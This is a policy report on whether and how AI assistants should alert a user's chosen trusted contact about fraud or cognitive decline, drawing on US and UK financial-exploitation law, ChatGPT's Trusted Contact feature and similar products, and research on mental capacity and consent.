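Congress has since moved to cover another part of the financial industry with the Financial Exploitation Prevention Act (H.R. 2478), which concerns people who hold mutual fund shares directly with the fund company instead of through a brokerage. The House passed it 414 to 2 on June 25, 2026 (Voteview, *119th Congress > House > Vote 587*, 2026). The Senate approved it by unanimous consent on November 18, and the next day it was awaiting President Trump's signature (Almazora, *Senate passes elder fraud bill letting mutual funds pause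 redemptions*, 2026). A nearly identical bill passed the House 419 to 0 in 2023 but died in the Senate.

Normally a fund has seven days to pay an investor who cashes in shares. The *Financial Exploitation Prevention Act of 2025* (Congressional Record, 2026) would let a fund postpone payment for 15 business days if it reasonably believed that someone was exploiting an investor who met the age or impairment test in FINRA's Rule 2165. The fund could add ten days after a further finding, and a court or state regulator could extend the delay. Funds could choose whether to take part, but those that did would have to ask each customer for a contact, as brokerages must.

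The trusted contact has a smaller role than under FINRA's rules, which require a brokerage to notify the contact within two business days of placing a hold. A fund would have to notify the contact only if it extended the delay, so the contact might hear nothing for the first three weeks, though the fund could call sooner.

The bill may not change much for funds either. According to the Congressional Budget Office, the SEC announced in 2018 that it would not take action against funds that delayed payments for this reason. The bill would turn that assurance into law.

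The bill doesn't apply to AI companies, and it probably won't lead to a law that does. It would give the SEC a year to consult seven other bodies and send Congress recommendations for further changes, but those recommendations would concern people who own securities. The seven bodies also don't include the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law against technology companies.

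### Legal risk with or without an alert

If none of these laws applies, an AI company is subject to ordinary liability law and faces legal risk whatever it does.

American courts generally don't require people to protect others from someone else's crimes, so a company whose assistant only talks to the woman about the "safe account" may owe her no duty to call anyone. That can change once the company offers to help. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of US case law, people who take on the task of protecting someone can be liable for doing it carelessly if that increases the danger or if the person relied on them. If the daughter stops checking her mother's bank statements because she expects an alert, and the software misses the scam, the family would have a better case than if the company had never offered alerts. It is unsettled how courts would apply this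 rule to a chatbot.

Sending the alert has its own risks. If it reveals more than the woman agreed to, the company may have broken its promises to her, even if it broke no privacy law. If it wrongly names her nephew as the thief, he could sue for defamation, and her consent wouldn't prevent that. Courts often excuse a mistaken warning given in good faith to protect someone, but the company may have to go through a lawsuit to learn whether its warning qualifies.

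The legally safest course for a company may therefore be to offer no trusted contact feature, or to limit it to the few situations where everyone expects a warning.

### What a brokerage knows that an AI company doesn't

PIABA argues that brokerages should have a duty to act because they hold the money, employ the staff and run the monitoring systems best placed to stop exploitation. By the same reasoning, an AI company should have a much weaker duty.

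A brokerage sees the payment itself and can compare a customer's request to wire $80,000 to a new account with ten years in which she never sent a wire. An AI company sees only what a user types, and she could be asking for a friend or writing a crime novel. A brokerage also has to check a customer's identity when it opens an account, so it knows her name, age and address. An AI company may have only an email address and an unverified birthday. The user's husband may also use her account, so the company could easily alert her daughter about something he wrote.

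An AI company may have evidence of exploitation that a bank lacks. Thieves often tell victims to lie to bank staff, for example by saying the money is for a new roof. A victim has less reason to lie to her AI assistant. She may ask it to help write messages to the thief, or tell it about an online romance months before she sends any money. This evidence can come early and show what she is thinking, but the company can't check it.

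That combination is a reasonable basis for warning the user and then, if necessary, calling someone who can check, but a poor basis for making an accusation to the police. AI companies can therefore adopt the parts of brokerage practice that help people choose and reach the right contact, but not the rules that depend on a verified age or control of the money.

The difference is smaller when an assistant can make payments, because it then sees the amount and the recipient and can refuse to send the money or wait until the user has spoken to someone. This is similar to a brokerage's hold, except that the user can still log in to her bank and pay the thief herself.

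### Laws on chatbots

Some newer laws require AI companies to respond to danger in a conversation. New York's law on AI companions, article 47 of its General Business Law, took effect in November 2025, and California's Senate Bill 243 followed in January 2026. Both cover adults as well as children.

New York requires companies to make reasonable efforts to detect when users express suicidal thoughts or talk of harming themselves, and to refer those users to a crisis service. California requires companies to have a procedure for preventing suicide and self-harm content, which includes the same kind of referral. From July 2027, companies must also report their number of referrals to the state of California each year, without identifying anyone. Californians injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

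Neither law requires a company to tell a relative, the police or Adult Protective Services about a particular user, because the referral is a message to the user. Fraud, confusion and memory loss don't trigger either law, so the woman could describe the "safe account" call in full without setting off any duty. Both laws focus on systems that can act as companions. California excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service, and a tool that only sorts someone's bills might not be covered either.

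A legislature could extend this approach to fraud without involving trusted contacts. It could require an assistant that recognizes a common scam to warn the user and provide her bank's published phone number. This would reveal nothing to anyone else and would help people who have named no contact. It would be less helpful to users whose memory is so poor that they forget the warning, who are also the users for whom an outside contact matters most.

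### How Britain does it

British law relies less on immunity and more on making financial firms responsible for results. Since July 2023, the Financial Conduct Authority's Consumer Duty has required firms to act to deliver good outcomes for ordinary customers and to avoid causing them foreseeable harm. One example of such harm in the regulator's guidance is customers falling for scams because a firm's detection systems or warnings were poor. The regulator also expects firms to take extra care with vulnerable customers, a broad definition that includes people affected by illness, bereavement or money trouble.

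British banks have a financial reason to protect customers from scams. Since October 2024, they have generally had to reimburse customers, up to £85,000, when a scammer tricks them into making a domestic bank transfer. A bank can refuse if the customer was grossly negligent, unless the customer was too vulnerable to protect themselves from that scam. Banks can also delay a suspicious payment by up to 72 hours longer than usual.

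A British bank therefore has a strong reason to intervene even without legal immunity. These rules don't apply to a general AI assistant either, unless its provider offers a regulated financial service. Extending the reimbursement rule to AI companies would make little sense while they can't stop the payment, and would push them to send alerts on weak evidence to protect themselves.

### Arguments over a safe harbor for AI companies

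A safe harbor could protect an AI company from specified lawsuits if the company alerted a user's named contact in good faith. NASAA's model act already includes such a provision for brokerages, which legislators could adapt.

The best argument for a safe harbor is that the law now favors AI companies that do nothing, because a company that offers alerts takes on risks that others avoid. These include claims from people who never agreed to anything, such as a user's nephew. In a survey cited by AARP, 56% of financial advisers who suspected exploitation did not report it, which suggests that fear of liability can matter. But the survey figure doesn't show how many stayed quiet for legal reasons, and AARP cited it before anyone could know whether the Senior Safe Act had made reporting more common.

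Legislators could also attach conditions to immunity, as the Senior Safe Act does by requiring training and reasonable care. A law for AI companies could add requirements that a trained employee review each alert, that the company not contact anyone it suspects of exploitation, and that it keep records a regulator can inspect.

Critics can reply that a company with clear consent needs little protection from its own users. If a user agreed that the company could tell her daughter about a suspected scam, she would have a weak case against it for doing so. Immunity would matter most when the company had gone beyond her consent or made a mistake. Mistakes would be common if AI companies were no more accurate than the people whose reports agencies now investigate. A woman whose abusive son received an alert about her plans to leave might have no right to sue. Making immunity depend on reasonable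 care would preserve some of these claims, but companies would still have to defend their decisions in court.

A safe harbor also wouldn't make any company offer alerts, just as FINRA's doesn't make any brokerage place a hold.

On balance, there is a reasonable case for a narrow safe harbor. It would cover an alert about a specific event, such as a transfer to a suspected thief, if the alert goes to the person the user chose and contains only what the user agreed to share. Telling the family that the user seems to have dementia would fall outside it, because that judgment is much less certain.

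The most difficult choice is whether to protect companies from liability when they fail to send an alert they should have sent. The Senior Safe Act protects disclosures only, and expressly leaves firms liable for other acts and omissions. An AI law copied from it would leave companies open to lawsuits from families who relied on an alert that never came, which may be the lawsuits that worry companies most. Protecting companies from these lawsuits would make them more willing to offer trusted contacts, but it would also remove a reason to make the alerts work. One compromise would be to protect a company from claims over missed alerts only if it had told both the user and the contact that the system misses cases, and had published how often it does.

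## ChatGPT's Trusted Contact and other working systems

OpenAI launched a trusted contact feature for ChatGPT without waiting for a safe harbor. It is the closest existing model for what a cognitively vulnerable user might need, but it covers only suicide and self-harm, so it wouldn't alert anyone about the "safe account" transfer.

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) raised the idea that users could opt in to letting ChatGPT reach a designated contact in severe cases. At the time, OpenAI might tell the police about a user who posed an imminent threat to other people, but it did not report users at risk of harming themselves because it considered their conversations too private. Alerting someone the user has chosen fits better with that concern for privacy.

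OpenAI first built alerts for parents. *Introducing parental controls* explains that software looks for signs that a teenager may be thinking about self-harm, and a small team reviews the case. If the team sees signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parents. The feature for adults, which followed on May 7, 2026, works much the same way, but the user chooses who gets the alert.

### From invitation to alert

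OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the process, and its help page, *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, gives the details. A user opens the settings and names one contact, who must be at least 18, or 19 in South Korea. The user must give the contact's email address and can add a phone number, which OpenAI strongly recommends. ChatGPT allows only one contact, whereas NASAA wants brokerages to consider allowing a second. The feature is available in most countries on personal accounts, but not on business or university accounts.

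The contact gets an invitation that explains the role and includes the user's name and email address. They have a week to accept. If they decline or don't reply, OpenAI tells the user, who can choose someone else.

ChatGPT requires the contact to accept an invitation, whereas US brokerages don't need the contact's agreement. An acceptance shows that the address works and that someone there is willing to help, which reduces the risk of alerting a stranger. But if the invitation expires and the user forgets to send another, the user has no contact. This is more likely to happen to people with poor memory.

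Once the contact has accepted, software scans the user's conversations for signs of a serious safety concern. If it flags one, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to reach out to the contact directly and suggests ways to start the conversation. If the user doesn't receive this warning, no reviewer reads the flagged conversation and no alert goes out.

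A small team of specially trained people then reviews the case. OpenAI aims to complete each review in under an hour but has not published how often it does. If the reviewers think there may be a serious concern, the contact gets a short message by email, text, WhatsApp or ChatGPT.

In the message, OpenAI tells the contact only that the user discussed suicide in a potentially worrying way, and asks the contact to check in. The message contains no quotations or transcripts. OpenAI's sample message also includes a link to advice on starting a supportive conversation, reassurance that contacts are not responsible for keeping the user safe, and a warning that the system may have misread the conversation.

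Either person can end the arrangement at any time. The user can change or remove the contact in the settings, and the contact can withdraw through OpenAI's help center.

An equally short message would work for fraud. The daughter doesn't need to read her mother's conversation to call and ask whether anyone has told her to move money. The warning to the user is harder to adapt to fraud. It would give the mother a chance to call her daughter first, but a thief coaching her by phone could tell her to remove her daughter from the settings before the review was over. Even an hour's review could be too slow if the mother was already on her way to the bank.

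OpenAI also has to keep data on contacts, some of whom may never have used ChatGPT. It stores their name, email address and any phone number the user supplied, and records whether they accepted, declined or later left. OpenAI says it uses the data only to run the feature and keep it secure. It keeps the data for as long as it is needed for the feature, or longer for legal reasons or to prevent abuse. It may share the data with companies that help run the feature, and with authorities when the law requires it or someone's safety depends on it.

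Where privacy law requires a legal basis for holding this data, OpenAI relies on its "legitimate interests" in offering safety features, not on the contact's consent. Contacts can object by declining the invitation or withdrawing later, but by then the user has already given OpenAI the contact's details.

### What can set off an alert

At launch, OpenAI described the trigger as a user discussing self-harm in a way that indicates a serious safety concern. By late August 2026, its help page mentioned only suicide. In late October, OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* also described the adult feature as being for serious safety concerns involving suicide. OpenAI may have narrowed the trigger to exclude self-harm without suicidal intent, or it may only have changed the wording.

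Neither version covers confusion, cognitive decline or fraud. The feature would not alert anyone if a user asked the same question ten times in an afternoon or described sending her savings to a man she had never met. OpenAI's October description does not indicate that the feature has been extended to these problems.

However, OpenAI has widened its alerts about teenagers. In July, Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off* that OpenAI would notify parents with linked accounts if it banned their child over violence. On August 1, OpenAI listed only self-harm and these bans as reasons for an alert. By late October, it had added behaviors that may be associated with disordered eating.

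The addition of disordered eating is relevant to cognitive decline because these alerts involve a tentative judgment about someone's health, while a suicide alert responds to an immediate danger. OpenAI is evidently willing to pass on some such judgments after human review. But parents have a responsibility for their child's health that adult children don't have for their parents', and cognitive decline may be harder to recognize in conversation.

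Either a teenager or a parent can unlink their accounts, and the parent gets a notice if the teenager does it. OpenAI's main help page on Trusted Contact doesn't mention a similar notice when an adult user removes a contact. If a thief persuaded the woman to remove her daughter, a notice could warn the daughter that something was wrong. But a notice could also alert an abusive contact that the user had removed them.

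### Whether people can find the setting

NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) tested how ChatGPT tells people about the feature. The reporter already used ChatGPT but had never seen the feature mentioned, and neither had her editor or several other users they asked. A colleague then opened a new account and saw no mention of it during sign-up.

When the colleague asked ChatGPT about the feature by voice, it replied that she might be thinking of another app. After the reporter insisted, ChatGPT said that the feature did exist and that users have to turn it on in the settings. It added that it couldn't notify anyone for a user who hadn't set the feature up.

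OpenAI told NPR that the feature did not yet work with ChatGPT's voice mode but that the company was working on it. A spokesperson added that ChatGPT "may" suggest naming a contact when someone types messages that indicate suicidal thoughts and significant distress. The test shows that a person can use ChatGPT regularly, or sign up for the first time, without hearing about the feature. It involved only a few people at one news organization, so it doesn't measure how many users have seen a prompt.

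Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention center at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that OpenAI should ideally offer the feature to everyone before an emergency. Psychologist Ursula Whiteside tried the set-up and found it simple, though she thought she might have struggled if she had been very upset. She and her colleagues had held focus groups with people who have experienced suicidal thoughts, who wanted to be able to name someone while they were thinking clearly.

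Another psychologist, Jennifer Lockman, thought people who had never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts might ignore a chatbot's suggestion to name a contact. People seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden to others. She also pointed out that a chatbot can't replace a trained professional who helps a patient work out whom to choose. Before the launch, Futurism pointed out that some people confide in ChatGPT because they don't want another person to know. People worried about their memory may keep quiet for similar reasons.

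An early invitation to choose a contact is even more important for cognitively vulnerable users. Someone in a suicidal crisis may still be able to choose a contact, and may be able to choose more carefully afterward, but a person with worsening dementia may never again be as able to choose as on the day they opened the account. Fewer than half of US investors report having a trusted contact even though brokerages have to ask, so OpenAI should expect a lower share if users have to find the option themselves.

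OpenAI told NPR that it had seen "good adoption" but hasn't published figures on how many people have named a contact, how many alerts it has sent or what happened to the users afterward. NPR estimated from OpenAI's data that more than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT. If one in a hundred of them had a contact, about 10,000 users a week might have conversations that need review, although OpenAI says serious cases are rare. Without the missing figures, it is hard to judge whether alerts help or whether human reviewers could keep up if OpenAI extended the alerts to fraud.

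### What other companies offer

Google, Anthropic and Meta don't appear to let adults choose a contact for their AI assistants to alert. Google's Gemini connects users to crisis services instead. *An update on our mental health work* (Jones Bell and Richardson, 2026) describes a one-touch option to call, text or chat with a crisis line. The option stays visible for the rest of the conversation.

Google may be preparing alerts for parents. Schenck and AssembleDebug (2026), in *Gemini prepares to let parents know when kids discuss self-harm*, found text in the code of Google's Android app telling children that Gemini would notify a parent about chats related to self-harm. Google had not released the feature by early November and may never do so. Schenck and AssembleDebug wondered whether the warning would stop teenagers from confiding in Gemini.

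Anthropic's assistant, Claude, also directs users to help. A small AI model scans conversations for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and can display a banner with crisis services. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* also describes a link to a tool for making a safety plan that includes people the user can turn to. Users have to reach out themselves, because Anthropic doesn't share conversations with the helplines or the nonprofit that provides the tool.

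Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026) announced alerts for parents who supervise a teenager's Instagram account. They cover conversations with Meta AI that suggest a risk of suicide or self-harm. A person reviews every flagged conversation, but if the teenager's intent is unclear, Meta alerts the parent anyway and accepts that some alerts will be false alarms. False alarms are easier to defend when a child's life may be at risk than when an adult may be getting forgetful.

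Meta is building a way to contact emergency services when an adult or teenage user may be about to take their own life. It already does this for posts on Facebook and Instagram, and made more than 19,000 such referrals in 2025. Emergency services can reach someone who has named no contact, but they are poorly suited to slow decline, and the user can't choose who comes.

Some devices already alert contacts an adult has chosen, but only after physical events. Android Authority says Google's Pixel Watch can notify chosen contacts and call emergency services after a fall, a car crash or a loss of pulse. The owner can pick different contacts for different events. An AI assistant could offer the same choice, so that a woman could have it alert her daughter about scams and her sister about health concerns.

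Pixel phones also have a safety check, which Google describes as an alarm that the owner has to answer. If the owner doesn't respond within 60 seconds, the phone texts their emergency contacts a link to their location. The owner can stop a false alarm by answering, but the check would fail with the woman in the "safe account" case, because she would answer at once and insist that she was fine.

### Assistants that involve caregivers

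Some assistants for people with cognitive impairment involve relatives more deeply than a trusted contact feature does. Yadav and colleagues built AI-Care, the voice assistant for people with Alzheimer's, as an addition to a caregiving platform that runs on a dedicated computer in the person's home. The person doesn't need to log in or work through menus, whereas setting up a contact in ChatGPT requires finding the right menu. Even simple tasks in menus take several steps, which can be too many for someone with dementia.

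AI-Care can refuse a request that conflicts with the caregiver's records, such as a to-do item that clashes with a known allergy. It logs these refusals, so a daughter could later see what her mother had tried to do. But Yadav and colleagues do not describe any alert that would prompt the daughter to check the log.

The four people who tried AI-Care were women with an average age of 84 who had already used the underlying platform for four weeks. All four wanted the assistant added to the platform. The researchers asked them whether the assistant seemed trustworthy, competent and likable, but not how they felt about a caregiver reading the log, so we can infer little from their approval about whether they would accept being monitored.

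Meng and colleagues provide better evidence on that question, from interviews about systems in everyday use. Their study covers 22 people with mild impairment, 12 with moderate and 11 with severe. Some of the systems combined generative AI with programmed rules, so it isn't always clear whether AI made the decision to involve a relative.

The lightest form of involvement left the user to contact the family. One system told a 70-year-old man with mild impairment to show its answer to his daughter instead of deciding by himself. He handed her the phone, and she told him what to do. A 68-year-old woman saw a warning to contact her family instead of handling an issue herself. She stopped, though she didn't fully understand the warning.

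That kind of response might save the woman who is about to make a transfer, if the assistant warns her in time. But someone who follows instructions without understanding them may also follow a thief's instructions.

Some health apps sent abnormal readings directly to caregivers. This feature is the closest match to a trusted contact alert, but the apps react to measurements rather than to what someone writes in a conversation.

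The strictest system gave a relative control. When a 60-year-old man with mild impairment tried to change the time of a reminder, the system required a family member to confirm the change with a face scan, which is a demanding check for a reminder.

### How reactions differed by severity

Almost all the people with mild impairment, and many with moderate impairment, described some conflict between the protections and their independence. A 67-year-old man objected to a system's instructions to consult his family about things he could decide himself. "I am an adult, and I should have my own dignity," he said. The man who couldn't change his reminder found the constant care suffocating. A 66-year-old woman complained that the protections turned tasks she could do alone into a series of steps involving other people.

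The 67-year-old resented having to get his family's approval, but he did not object to caution itself. When he asked a medical assistant about his dizziness, it gave several possible causes and told him to contact a doctor, and he trusted it more because it did not claim to know the answer. This is only one man's reaction, but it suggests that an assistant could give quite firm warnings and still save alerts to relatives for serious cases.

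People with more advanced impairment seemed to object less. A 69-year-old man with moderate impairment told the researchers that getting such limited information would once have made him angry but now suited him. A relative caring for a woman in the study said the woman did whatever she was told and showed no sign of minding.

Caregivers were generally more favorable. One doctor valued human checks because at least a doctor could be held accountable. A company that judged its alerts by caregivers' opinions could easily conclude that everyone was happy with the alerts.

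The study can't show that people with severe impairment mind less, because caregivers spoke for all 11 of them. Caregivers also spoke for three people with moderate impairment, while everyone with mild impairment spoke for themselves. Comparing the mild and severe groups therefore also compares people's own complaints with caregivers' impressions. Meng and colleagues recognized this and drew conclusions about feelings only from the 31 people they interviewed directly.

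They offer other explanations for the apparent calm. People with severe impairment used the systems less often and for simpler tasks, and caregivers did much of the work for them. Some people may have adjusted to the restrictions, and others may no longer have been able to explain what bothered them.

Meng and colleagues count seven doctors and seven relatives among the caregivers in one part of the paper, but six doctors and eight relatives in another. The difference is small, but it could matter because a doctor who sees a patient at a clinic may miss frustration that a husband sees at home.

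The researchers interviewed participants once and didn't check their memories against usage records. The study therefore can't show how often these protections took effect, whether they prevented any harm, or how one person's views changed as their impairment progressed. It also didn't test a contact chosen in advance who hears only about serious problems. Participants complained most strongly about checks on routine decisions, so people might resent a rare alert much less.

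Rare alerts could still change what people are willing to type. A 65-year-old man with mild impairment told Meng and colleagues that he didn't dare say everything after a system warned him it was recording. If users react the same way to a notice that the company may contact their family, the assistant will have less evidence in the cases where it needs evidence most.

Meng and colleagues recommend letting users help set the conditions for involving a caregiver and state which decisions they can make alone. A company could ask about both when a user names a trusted contact, but it can't be sure who is answering. One 71-year-old woman with mild impairment said her son had configured some of her settings and checked which ones to turn on. A son could likewise name himself as his mother's trusted contact, and the company would see only an invitation and an acceptance.

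## Capacity and consent

A user's consent counts only if she had the capacity to give it, even when nobody else has changed her settings. Capacity is specific to a decision and a time. A woman with early dementia may be able to choose her daughter as a trusted contact on Tuesday but unable to weigh up the sale of her house that same day, and by Friday she may be too confused to choose anyone.

### What the law requires

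The *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which applies in England and Wales, requires people to assume that a person has capacity unless someone establishes otherwise. They must also take all practicable steps to help the person decide before concluding that the person can't. An unwise decision is not enough to prove incapacity, and neither is someone's age, appearance or medical condition. American states have their own rules, but most also presume capacity.

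Under the Act, people lack capacity for a decision if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain, even a temporary one, leaves them unable to do any one of these things:

- understand the relevant information
- retain it
- use or weigh it in making the decision
- communicate the decision, by any means.

The relevant information includes the foreseeable consequences of each option and of not deciding. Under section 3, a person who can follow an explanation in simple words or pictures counts as understanding the information, and remembering it only briefly doesn't rule out capacity.

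A woman who names her daughter as her trusted contact on Tuesday and forgets by Thursday may still have made a valid choice. But the company would need to remind her of it, or the first alert to her daughter will feel like a betrayal. Wanting to move her savings to a "safe account" doesn't show that she lacks capacity either, because cognitively healthy people fall for the same scam.

### The four abilities

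Clinicians often use a framework that psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and psychologist Thomas Grisso developed for decisions about medical treatment. It overlaps heavily with the English test. *Standardization of criteria in MacCAT‐T and MacCAT‐CR* (Karneboge, von Boehn and Haberstroh, 2025) defines the framework's four abilities, and each has a counterpart in choosing a trusted contact.

- Understanding means grasping the information. The woman can explain that the company may message her daughter if it suspects a scam.
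- Appreciation means seeing that the information applies to oneself. She accepts that a thief might one day fool her, and that her daughter would then hear about it.
- Reasoning means comparing the options and their consequences. She prefers her daughter to her neighbor because her daughter answers the phone and the neighbor gossips.
- Expressing a choice means communicating a clear and consistent decision. She names her daughter and doesn't switch to someone else each time the question comes up.

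Appreciation is the hardest to judge. A man might describe the feature perfectly and insist that his memory is excellent, a week after a doctor told him otherwise. *The WALLET Study* (Lichtenberg, Tarraf and colleagues, 2022) reports that Appelbaum and Grisso consider unawareness of one's own deficits, along with delusions and distortions, the most common cause of trouble with appreciation. But a man who merely thinks he is too clever for scammers doesn't lack capacity, since many healthy people think the same.

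### Two structured interviews

The best-known interview for treatment decisions is the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment, or MacCAT-T. A clinician explains the patient's condition and a proposed treatment, then asks the patient to repeat the main points, say whether those points apply to them, compare the options and choose one. *Anxiety Impacts Consent Capacity to Treatment in Alzheimer's Disease* describes the scoring, which gives two points for an adequate answer, one for a partly sufficient answer and none for an insufficient answer. The maximum is six points for understanding, four for appreciation, eight for reasoning and two for expressing a choice.

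Trained interviewers using the MacArthur tool give very similar scores. In *The Greek version of the MacArthur competence assessment tool for treatment*, Bilanakis, Vratsista and colleagues (2013) examined 39 psychiatric inpatients and found correlations between raters of 0.93 to 1 on individual items, where 1 means perfect agreement.

But the tool has no pass mark, so two clinicians can agree on every score and still disagree about whether the patient has capacity. *Assessing the Competence of Persons With Alzheimer's Disease in Providing Informed Consent* compares two pass marks on the same group of people with Alzheimer's. It reports that 84% failed on at least one ability when the pass mark was based on normal performance, and 62% when it was based on expert judgment.

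The Lichtenberg Financial Decision Rating Scale has 56 items, which a clinician asks about a real financial decision the person faces. The items cover the four abilities, how well the person knows their own finances, whether they are lonely or depressed, and whether someone may be influencing or exploiting them. Lichtenberg and colleagues report that earlier studies confirmed agreement between raters. *A scoping review of financial decision-making measures in midlife and beyond* calls the scale the most comprehensive measure it found, but only 1.8% of the studies reviewed had used it. In those studies, an examiner always asked the questions.

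A shorter version, the LFDSS, has a cut-off score for high risk. In *The LFDSS Detects High-Risk Financial Decision-Making in Cognitively Vulnerable Older Adults*, Campbell and Lichtenberg (2019) gave it to 73 healthy people and 45 with cognitive impairment, and found that the impaired group scored above the cut-off significantly more often. A company can't tell from this difference between groups how often the cut-off would be wrong about an individual.

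Few clinicians use tools like these. Karneboge and colleagues cite a survey in which only 4% of psychiatrists used the MacCAT-T in practice. It takes 20 to 25 minutes, and someone has to adapt it to each treatment.

### How often clinicians disagree

In *Consistency of Physician Judgments of Capacity to Consent in Mild Alzheimer's Disease*, Marson (1997) had five experienced physicians watch videotapes of people answering standard questions about consenting to treatment. The physicians' judgments agreed 98% of the time for 16 healthy older people, but only 56% of the time for 29 people with mild Alzheimer's. For the Alzheimer's group, kappa was 0.14, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance and 1 means perfect agreement. With so few physicians and patients, even that slight agreement beyond chance could have been luck.

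Physicians agree more often about competency when they know exactly what to look for. In *Consistency of physicians' legal standard and personal judgments of competency* (Marson, 2000), five physicians applied specific legal standards to each videotape before giving their own opinion. Their opinions about 21 people with Alzheimer's agreed 76% of the time, with a kappa of 0.48. The physicians agreed most on whether a patient had stated a choice and least on whether the patient appreciated its consequences. About half of these patients had moderate Alzheimer's, so clearer cases may account for some of the improvement.

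In hospitals, clinicians miss many people who lack capacity. *Assessment of the capacity to consent to treatment* (Fassassi, Bianchi and colleagues, 2009) covered 195 patients on a medical ward. Of these, 38 were unconscious or so impaired that they plainly couldn't consent. A senior psychiatrist judged that 14 of the other 157 also lacked capacity. The study's percentages imply that experienced ward clinicians identified eight of those 14 and wrongly doubted the capacity of about five of the remaining 143. The psychiatrist may also have been wrong about some patients, since no laboratory test can confirm whether someone has capacity.

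The physicians in Marson's study disagreed most about people with mild impairment, who are also best placed to benefit from naming a contact. An AI company therefore can't be certain whether each user has capacity by paying a doctor to check.

### Why a diagnosis or a score doesn't settle it

Karneboge and colleagues cite research in which up to 20% of people with mild cognitive impairment lacked the capacity to consent to treatment, so most could decide for themselves. They also warn that people tend to underestimate capacity in Alzheimer's patients and overestimate it in those with mild impairment, apparently because they judge by the diagnosis.

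People with early Alzheimer's can score only slightly below healthy people on tests of medical decision-making capacity. Vossberg, Rolfes and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Decision‐Making Capacity in Early‐Stage Alzheimer Patients*, gave the MacCAT-T, a test of capacity to consent to treatment, to 30 patients and 30 healthy people. The patients averaged 5.08 out of 6 for understanding, compared with 5.50 for the healthy group. The groups didn't differ significantly on appreciation, reasoning or expressing a choice, but the study was small enough to miss real differences. Other patients might also do worse, because over half of those in the study had university degrees, compared with 13% of the healthy group.

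Memory and attention tests measure skills that a decision draws on, not the ability to make the decision. *Considerations for legal, ethical, and effective practice in dementia research* warns that standard cognitive tests are not enough to determine capacity, which also changes with the surroundings, the people present and the choice at hand. In *Optimizing Advance Care Planning in Dementia*, about 96% of a group of experts from 33 countries agreed that clinicians should assume capacity, treat it as fluctuating and specific to each decision, and not always insist on a formal assessment.

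### What an assistant lacks

An assistant could ask the MacCAT-T questions without tiring or skipping any. Having only text needn't be a barrier to assessing capacity. A panel of experts who read transcripts of structured interviews with 40 hospital inpatients agreed well about who had capacity, with an average kappa of 0.76.

But those experts were reading answers that a clinician had obtained in person from a patient whose identity and medical history the hospital knew. An assistant can't see whether the woman is alone or somebody beside her is telling her what to type. It often can't check what she tells it either, whereas a clinician could ask the family or look at her records. If she says her daughter lives nearby and visits every Sunday, she may be right, or her daughter may have moved abroad three years ago.

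The assistant may also give her the answers. If it explains the feature and she scrolls up and copies the explanation, she will seem to understand it even if she doesn't. A clinician can avoid this problem by putting the leaflet away before asking her to explain what it said.

For these reasons, an assistant shouldn't certify that a user has capacity, and it certainly shouldn't declare that she lacks it. It can instead check whether she has understood one particular choice and record what she said.

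### How much capacity the choice needs

A power of attorney can let someone else sell a person's house, so the person granting it needs to understand what the attorney could do, what might go wrong and how to cancel the arrangement. For a lasting power of attorney in England and Wales, an independent person must also certify that she understands it and that nobody is pressuring her. A trusted contact only receives a message, so a user choosing one has less to understand, and a mistake usually does less harm.

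Research on consent to medical trials supports the idea that people can often choose someone to decide for them even when they can't make a harder decision themselves. The medical news outlet MDedge describes a study in which the psychiatrist Scott Kim and his colleagues interviewed 188 people with Alzheimer's. Five psychiatrists then judged 82 of them capable of consenting to a low-risk trial and only 31 capable of consenting to a high-risk one. But of the 106 who could not consent even to the low-risk trial, 40 could still appoint someone to make research decisions for them.

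The same figures show that appointing a representative can be difficult too. Of the 157 people who couldn't consent to the high-risk trial, 71 (more than a third of everyone in the study) couldn't appoint a representative either. Agreement among the psychiatrists on each of the three kinds of decision was only fair to moderate, with group kappas of 0.40 to 0.45.

A research representative makes decisions, which is a bigger responsibility than receiving a text, so more people should be able to name a trusted contact than a research representative. But most people know what it means for a daughter to decide on their behalf, and fewer will have thought about software reading their conversations and an employee deciding whether to contact her. The woman may easily choose a contact but have great difficulty understanding what she is agreeing to. If so, the company could offer her the simplest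 version, which only allows it to ask her daughter to call her.

### What a valid setup would show

Clicking "I agree" is weak evidence that a user understands what they are agreeing to. A 69-year-old man with mild impairment told Meng and colleagues that a system had warned him it was recording, but he didn't really understand what that meant, and it made him uneasy.

A better method is teach-back, in which doctors ask patients to explain the plan in their own words. Before turning the feature on, the assistant could ask the woman who will be told, what they will be told, and when. A good answer might be that if she seems to be sending money to a scammer, the company will text her daughter Anna to ring her, but won't show Anna what she wrote. She should also know how to remove Anna, and be able to name one thing she might dislike, such as Anna asking questions about her money. The English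 test requires people to understand foreseeable consequences, and questions from Anna are the most likely one.

If a user says that Anna, her trusted contact, will now look after her account, she has confused a trusted contact with a power of attorney. The assistant should explain the difference and check her understanding again, perhaps on another day. Failing once doesn't show that she lacks capacity, because the explanation may have been bad.

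Repeating an explanation probably helps more than adding visual aids. Vossberg and colleagues showed about half of their patients a brain scan, a diagram and a box of the medicine being discussed. Those patients scored no better than the others, though the groups were too small to rule out a benefit. The researchers suspect that the scan and diagram were distracting, and they cite a review that found longer discussions and improved consent forms more useful. An AI assistant can easily hold long discussions.

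The company could also have people check a sample of its setups. *Project DECIDE II*, a trial of support for people with dementia who are making advance care decisions, is a suitable model. Dementia care managers judge whether each person has the capacity to make an advance directive. If the person agrees to be recorded, a doctor or psychotherapist independently judges the same conversation, so the researchers can see how often the two disagree.

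The company should ask for consent to alerts about scams separately from consent to alerts about memory problems. US brokerages combine the two in one notice. The company should save the user's answers to both questions in the user's own words, with the date, because years later they may be the best evidence of what the user wanted.

### When to ask

Most users have the capacity to name a trusted contact at sign-up, and asking everyone then means nobody has to feel singled out. But many will skip the question, as many brokerage customers evidently do, and a user who names her husband at 40 may be divorced by 70.

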